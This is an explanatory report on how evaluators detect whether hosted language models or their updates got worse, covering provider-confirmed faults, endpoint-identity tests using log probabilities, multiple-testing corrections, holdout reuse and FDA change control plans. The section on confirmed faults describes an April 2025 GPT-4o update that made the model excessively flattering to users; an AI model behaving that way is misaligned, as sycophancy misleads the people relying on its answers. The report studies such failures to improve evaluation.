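None of these differences in accuracy was significant, so a month of flat scores could not rule out even a switch to the previous model. The monthly comparison is more precise than these short trials, but NinjaHawk has not shown that it would detect such a switch. Answer length was much more informative, falling by at least 23% in all three trials but changing by only about 3% during the month. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not substantially cut the model's reasoning on these questions.

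### Faults that providers confirmed

Providers have sometimes confirmed that a model or product got worse, which makes it possible to ask why their tests had missed it.

When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, its own evaluations "generally looked good". Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give the old and new versions to different users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had asked testers to look at tone and style without mentioning sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the favorable user ratings.

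More runs of the same evaluations would not have helped, because none of them measured the trait that had changed. The A/B test was misleading, because people tend to like flattery and could rate a more flattering model higher. OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's early assessment that the changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. An evaluator therefore has to test the finished update, even after every part of it has passed.

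Measurement error was a larger part of the problem in Anthropic's server faults of August and September 2025. The faults affected only some requests, and Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice that a faulty upgrade of the serving software affected some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August. A test run at one random moment each month would have had about an 8% chance of falling within that period. Using a dated model name would not have helped, because the weights had not changed.

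The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 had three separate causes. LeadDev, a site for software engineers, gives the dates. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session. On April 16, it added the 25-word limit to the system prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users' complaints did not match because each change affected different users at different times.

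Anthropic found that the problems had not affected its API, which other companies' programs use to access the model. An evaluator who tested Claude through the API would correctly have found no change, even though Claude Code users had good reason to complain. A test like LiveNerf might also have missed the problems. It uses a fixed version of Claude Code, so it would not include changes introduced in a new version, and its questions are separate, so it would not reveal a bug that appears only in long sessions. To find out whether a product has become worse, an evaluator has to test the current version with its default settings, on tasks as long as the ones its users do.

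### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An evaluator can test whether an endpoint, meaning a model as one provider offers it, still draws its answers from the same probability distribution, instead of looking for a change in accuracy. The null hypothesis is that any given answer is equally likely from two endpoints, or from one endpoint on two dates. This test needs no answer key, and it can detect a change that makes the model neither better nor worse.

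In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a very cheap version. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the token itself. These values vary slightly between identical requests, for the rounding reasons described earlier, so the evaluator needs several requests from each date. For each token, the evaluator averages the log probabilities from each date and takes the difference, ignoring its sign. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all the tokens:

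S = mean of |average on first date − average on second date|

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in March and −0.7, −1.1 and −3.3 in June. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this, the evaluator pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 4 of the splits give 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the evaluator concludes that something changed.

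Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on five small open models and 290 slightly altered copies, which they made by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. They compared it with a test of 100 algebra questions and with model equality testing, an earlier method that compares the text of longer answers. The detection score in the table is the chance that an altered model gives a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

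| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |

The difference between the first two scores could be chance, but log probabilities were clearly better at detecting the smallest changes, such as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and cost far less. The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

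The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which several companies host under the same name. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no change between June and December 2025. This period includes Tschisgale and Wulff's experiment but ended before Liu's, so it does not cover June 2026. The OpenAI result is based on a combined 6.9 years of observation across endpoints, so a rate of up to about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year is still plausible.

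Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. To avoid false alarms, the researchers had counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, but at least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the software labels tokens.

If a test like this finds no change between March and June, a difference between the two months' benchmark scores is more likely to be measurement error. But the test would probably miss a bug that affects only long sessions, or a faulty server that handles 1% of requests. If the test does find a change, the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or different hardware, so the evaluator still has to rerun the benchmark to learn whether the model became better or worse.

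Many providers don't return log probabilities, so other methods use only the text of the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes one such method, *B3IT*, which looks for prompts on which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. On these prompts, a slight change in the model can change which token it produces. After detecting a change, the evaluator may need to find new prompts, because the old ones may no longer produce near-ties.

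For open models, the evaluator can run the published weights and compare them with what a provider serves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes collecting one answer from the provider and many from the evaluator's own copy for each prompt, then ranking the provider's answer among the copy's answers by a numerical score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so provider answers that keep landing near one end show that the models differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating the comparison answers by calculating how probable the provider's answers are under the published weights. It first estimates the provider's temperature, because a different temperature would also change those probabilities.

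An outside evaluator of a closed model has no copy of the earlier version and can compare the current model only with saved answers, so monitoring has to begin before the change. A provider could also defeat any of these tests by recognizing the test prompts and sending them to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore discuss cryptographic attestation, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it. An evaluator could then verify that two answers came from the same configuration without seeing the weights. But the provider would have to install and run the system. At commercial scale that takes suitable hardware and a lot of engineering, and AI systems do not yet have the infrastructure to manage the cryptographic keys.

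## Testing a long series of updates

Even if an evaluator tests each update carefully, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of updates tested. Suppose a developer releases 20 updates that change nothing, and the evaluator tests each for a difference at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

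The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the tests. Each of the 20 tests then uses a significance level of 0.25%, so a difference has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. This makes real changes harder to detect. In the earlier example with 500 questions and four answers per question, the minimum detectable change rises from 2.5 points to 3.5.

An evaluator can instead rerun both versions after an alarm and act only if the second comparison also shows a significant difference in the same direction. About 1 in 800 updates that change nothing would be flagged both times (0.05 × 0.025), so the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm in 20 such updates is about 2.5%. But if each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

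### Small losses that add up

A series of sound tests can also miss a real decline. Suppose the evaluator accepts any update that is at most 2 points worse than the version before it. Ten updates that each lose 1.5 points will all pass, and the model will end up 15 points worse. More precise measurement would not prevent this, because every update really is within the limit. The evaluator can catch the decline by comparing each version with the original, since the second update is already 3 points below it and fails.

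Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when each new drug may be slightly worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem for medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. They simulated a diagnostic program judged by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

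In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Any single proposal was therefore acceptable, but two in a row made the program worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the final sensitivity under four approval policies. Final specificity was within half a point of sensitivity in every case.

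| Each update must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the latest version allowed a loss of about 7 points. Comparing it with the original prevented that loss but worked badly in the second simulation, because once the program had improved by about 10 points, a later version could lose most of the gain and still compare well with the original. To protect both the starting level and later gains, an evaluator therefore has to compare each update with more than one earlier version.

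The policy in the last row also limits errors over the whole series. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds at or below 0.2. It divides this limit among the updates, giving each roughly 0.2 ÷ 15, or 1.3%, and can reuse an update's share once that update is more than 15 rounds old.

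The new version is tested against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Each test can use the update's full 1.3% error allowance. A version can be wrongly approved only if it passes the first test it should fail, and the chance of that is at most 1.3%, however many tests follow.

This protection slows good updates. When every proposed update improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the series was 75.3% under this policy and 77.1% when updates only had to match the latest version. A variant of the policy restores some of the error allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous best. Neither policy can guarantee a low error rate forever without blocking many good updates, so Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the program thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle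 the updates in between.

The guarantees also assume that a version that is better than another stays better. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept reversing, the strict policy approved versions that looked better only temporarily. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original program. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that this kind of error control works only if the patient data come from the same distribution throughout.

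### Choosing updates by their scores on the same questions

Feng and colleagues tested updates only on data from new patients, but AI developers often use the same benchmark for years and may use its scores to decide which version to release.

Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good candidates, scores each once on the same 500 questions and releases the one with the highest score. The scores differ partly because of run-to-run variation, which has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points if the within-question variance is 0.08, as in the earlier example. They also differ because the candidates do well on different questions. The standard deviation from this source is about 0.45 points if ω² is 0.02. The highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 2.5 points too high.

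Rerunning the winner removes about 2.2 of those points. The other 0.3 remains because the winner really is slightly better on these 500 questions, though not on others like them. Its true score on the benchmark has risen, so good test-retest reliability does not prevent this error. If the developer builds the next 20 candidates from the winner and repeats the process for ten rounds, the benchmark will overstate accuracy on new questions by almost 3 points. This can happen even if no question leaks into the training data.

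A developer who deliberately exploits the scores can inflate them much more. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the worst-case inflation after i versions on a benchmark of N questions is proportional to √(i ÷ N), so quadrupling the number of versions doubles it and quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

Ordinary corrections for multiple tests do not solve this problem. If the developer fixes T versions in advance, a standard formula gives the number of questions needed to keep every score within ε of its value on the whole pool of questions, with probability 1 − δ:

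questions = ln(2T ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

About 8,400 questions are enough to measure the scores of all 20 versions to within 2 points, with 95% probability. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that this guarantee fails when each version depends on the previous one's result. Using a new set of questions for each version restores the guarantee, but multiplies the total by 20, to about 167,000.

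### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a cheaper solution, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes. The developer works freely with one set of questions, and someone else keeps a second, hidden set (the holdout). For each new version, a program then does the following:

1. It scores the version on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as 2 points, after adding some random noise.
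3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the score on the open set. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering, and the developer needs a new hidden set.

Suppose a version scores 76% on the open questions and 75% on the hidden ones. The program would usually return 76%. If the next version scores 82% and 75%, the program might return 75.6%, and the developer learns that most of the gain does not carry over to the hidden questions. The noise keeps any one hidden question from having much effect on the returned score, so the developer cannot work out which questions to target. Tests where the two scores agree do not count toward the developer's limit, so a developer whose improvements are real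 can test many versions.

The method needs a large hidden set. It limits what the replies reveal through differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. The amount revealed is at most 2B ÷ (σn), where B is the budget, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of hidden questions. With 500 questions, a budget of 10 and a limit of 1 on the amount revealed, the noise would typically be about 4 points, which is too much to measure a 2-point change.

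Telling the developer less about test results can make smaller test sets usable. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), by a group that included researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the developer learns only whether each modification passed. Each of the two possible results can lead to a different next modification, so three rounds involve at most seven possible modifications (1 + 2 + 4), and the evaluator can correct for all seven.

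Ten rounds would involve 1,023 tests, and dividing a 5% error rate equally among them would make each one extremely strict. The researchers therefore used procedures that pass a successful test's share of the error rate on to later tests. They also used the fact that successive modifications are similar and so tend to succeed or fail together.

### How much reuse inflates scores in practice

Researchers have checked for this inflation by building new test sets for old benchmarks. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarizes the best-known replications, which covered the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but mainly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones.

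Reuse was probably not the main cause, because newer models still did better than older ones on the new test. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that the developers of newer models had had more time to adapt to the old test, so if reuse were the main cause, those models should have lost their advantage on the new one. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a follow-up study of about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website, found little sign of substantial inflation. The Kaggle evidence is cleaner because the organizers had fresh test data from the same source.

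One possible explanation is that successive models make similar mistakes, so choosing among them reveals little about the test. Another is that many of these tasks have many possible answers, which makes a test harder to exploit, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Benchmarks of yes-or-no questions would then be easier to exploit.

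Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 small image and language models and repeatedly chose the best of 30 training configurations, either by its score on separate validation data or by its score on the test itself. Choosing on the test raised the average test score by 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and task. In 35 of 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

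The comparison with noise is less reassuring for a series of updates, because noise averages out over many comparisons while selection always raises the score. When the researchers selected every model by its test score, the rankings hardly changed, because all the scores rose by similar amounts. When they selected only one model at a time that way and compared it with rivals chosen on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up in the rankings. The comparison is similarly unfair if a developer chose the new version by its benchmark score but did not choose the original that way. The experiment also covered only one round of selection.

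Developers can limit the damage from reusing a test set by keeping several in reserve. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends using a new one for each round of evaluation and then moving it to the validation data, where developers can use it freely.

### Change control plans for medical devices

US medical-device rules now let the FDA approve a series of updates in advance. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an AI device has to apply to the FDA again. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can later make them without reapplying.

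FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from them. The modification protocol sets the acceptance criteria in advance and explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes.

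The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If an update doesn't meet the acceptance criteria or goes beyond the listed changes, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. The current edition of the guidance, which the FDA issued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts.

US law also guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must match the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. A modified version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

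A minority of manufacturers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, more than half of them in radiology. The FDA's August 2026 clearance of Concentriq AP-Dx, software for examining tissue samples, also included a plan, according to Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026).

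*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under such a plan. IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for IMVARIA, compared it with the original on the same 300 patients. The plan had specified in advance that the new version could be at most 10 points worse.

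| | Original | Update | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed, and would have done so even with a limit of 2 points. The 10-point limit was generous, since it would have allowed a version with a sensitivity of 31%, which would miss about a quarter of the cases that the original found. The update detected three more of the 83 patients with the disease, so the gain in sensitivity could be chance. Comparing the update with the original protects against gradual decline, but if IMVARIA chose many future versions by their results on these 300 patients, the scores would drift upwards.

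### Why general-purpose models are harder

IMVARIA could write down its acceptance criteria because Fibresolve takes one kind of input and answers one question, and doctors can establish the right answer for each patient. A general-purpose model does far more tasks. If a developer required each update to pass 50 independent tests, each on a different kind of behavior, a harmless update with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Looser limits would let through more harmless updates, but also more updates that made the model worse.

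A longer list would still omit problems that nobody expected, such as the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. Changes to a language model are also harder to specify than Fibresolve's update, which added three inputs, because one update can alter the model's knowledge, style and safety training at once. A company that builds a product on another company's hosted model may not control when the model changes.

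Grading is also difficult because many of a general-purpose model's answers can't be checked against a fixed answer key. Evaluators therefore use LLM judges, which can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks after modifying a device, but does not settle what evidence they would need if a judge selected the change. By November, the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

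### Monitoring between updates

Evaluators who test a model every day can use a control chart, a method from factory quality control. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a score falls more than three standard errors below the baseline. If daily scores average 70% with a standard error of 2 points, the limit is 64%. A lasting 2-point drop would take 44 days on average to trigger the alarm.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting drops sooner by adding them up:

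new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + baseline − today's score − allowance)

With an allowance of 1 point and an alarm at a total of 10, the chart would detect the same 2-point drop in about 10 days on average. If the model had not changed, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 930 days. Sequential tests, which have a similar purpose, set stricter thresholds than a single test so that an evaluator can check results repeatedly and stop early without raising the overall rate of false alarms.

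All of these methods need a stable and accurate baseline. If the evaluator sets it at 71% instead of 70%, the CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm about every 38 days. An error of that size is quite possible if the baseline is the average of only ten days of scores, which has a standard error of 0.6 points. The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent, but a server fault lasting several days would make them correlated.

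After an approved update, the evaluator has to measure a new baseline, or the change will keep showing up on the chart. But a chart that is reset after every update cannot detect a decline spread over many updates, so the evaluator also needs to keep comparing the model with the original.
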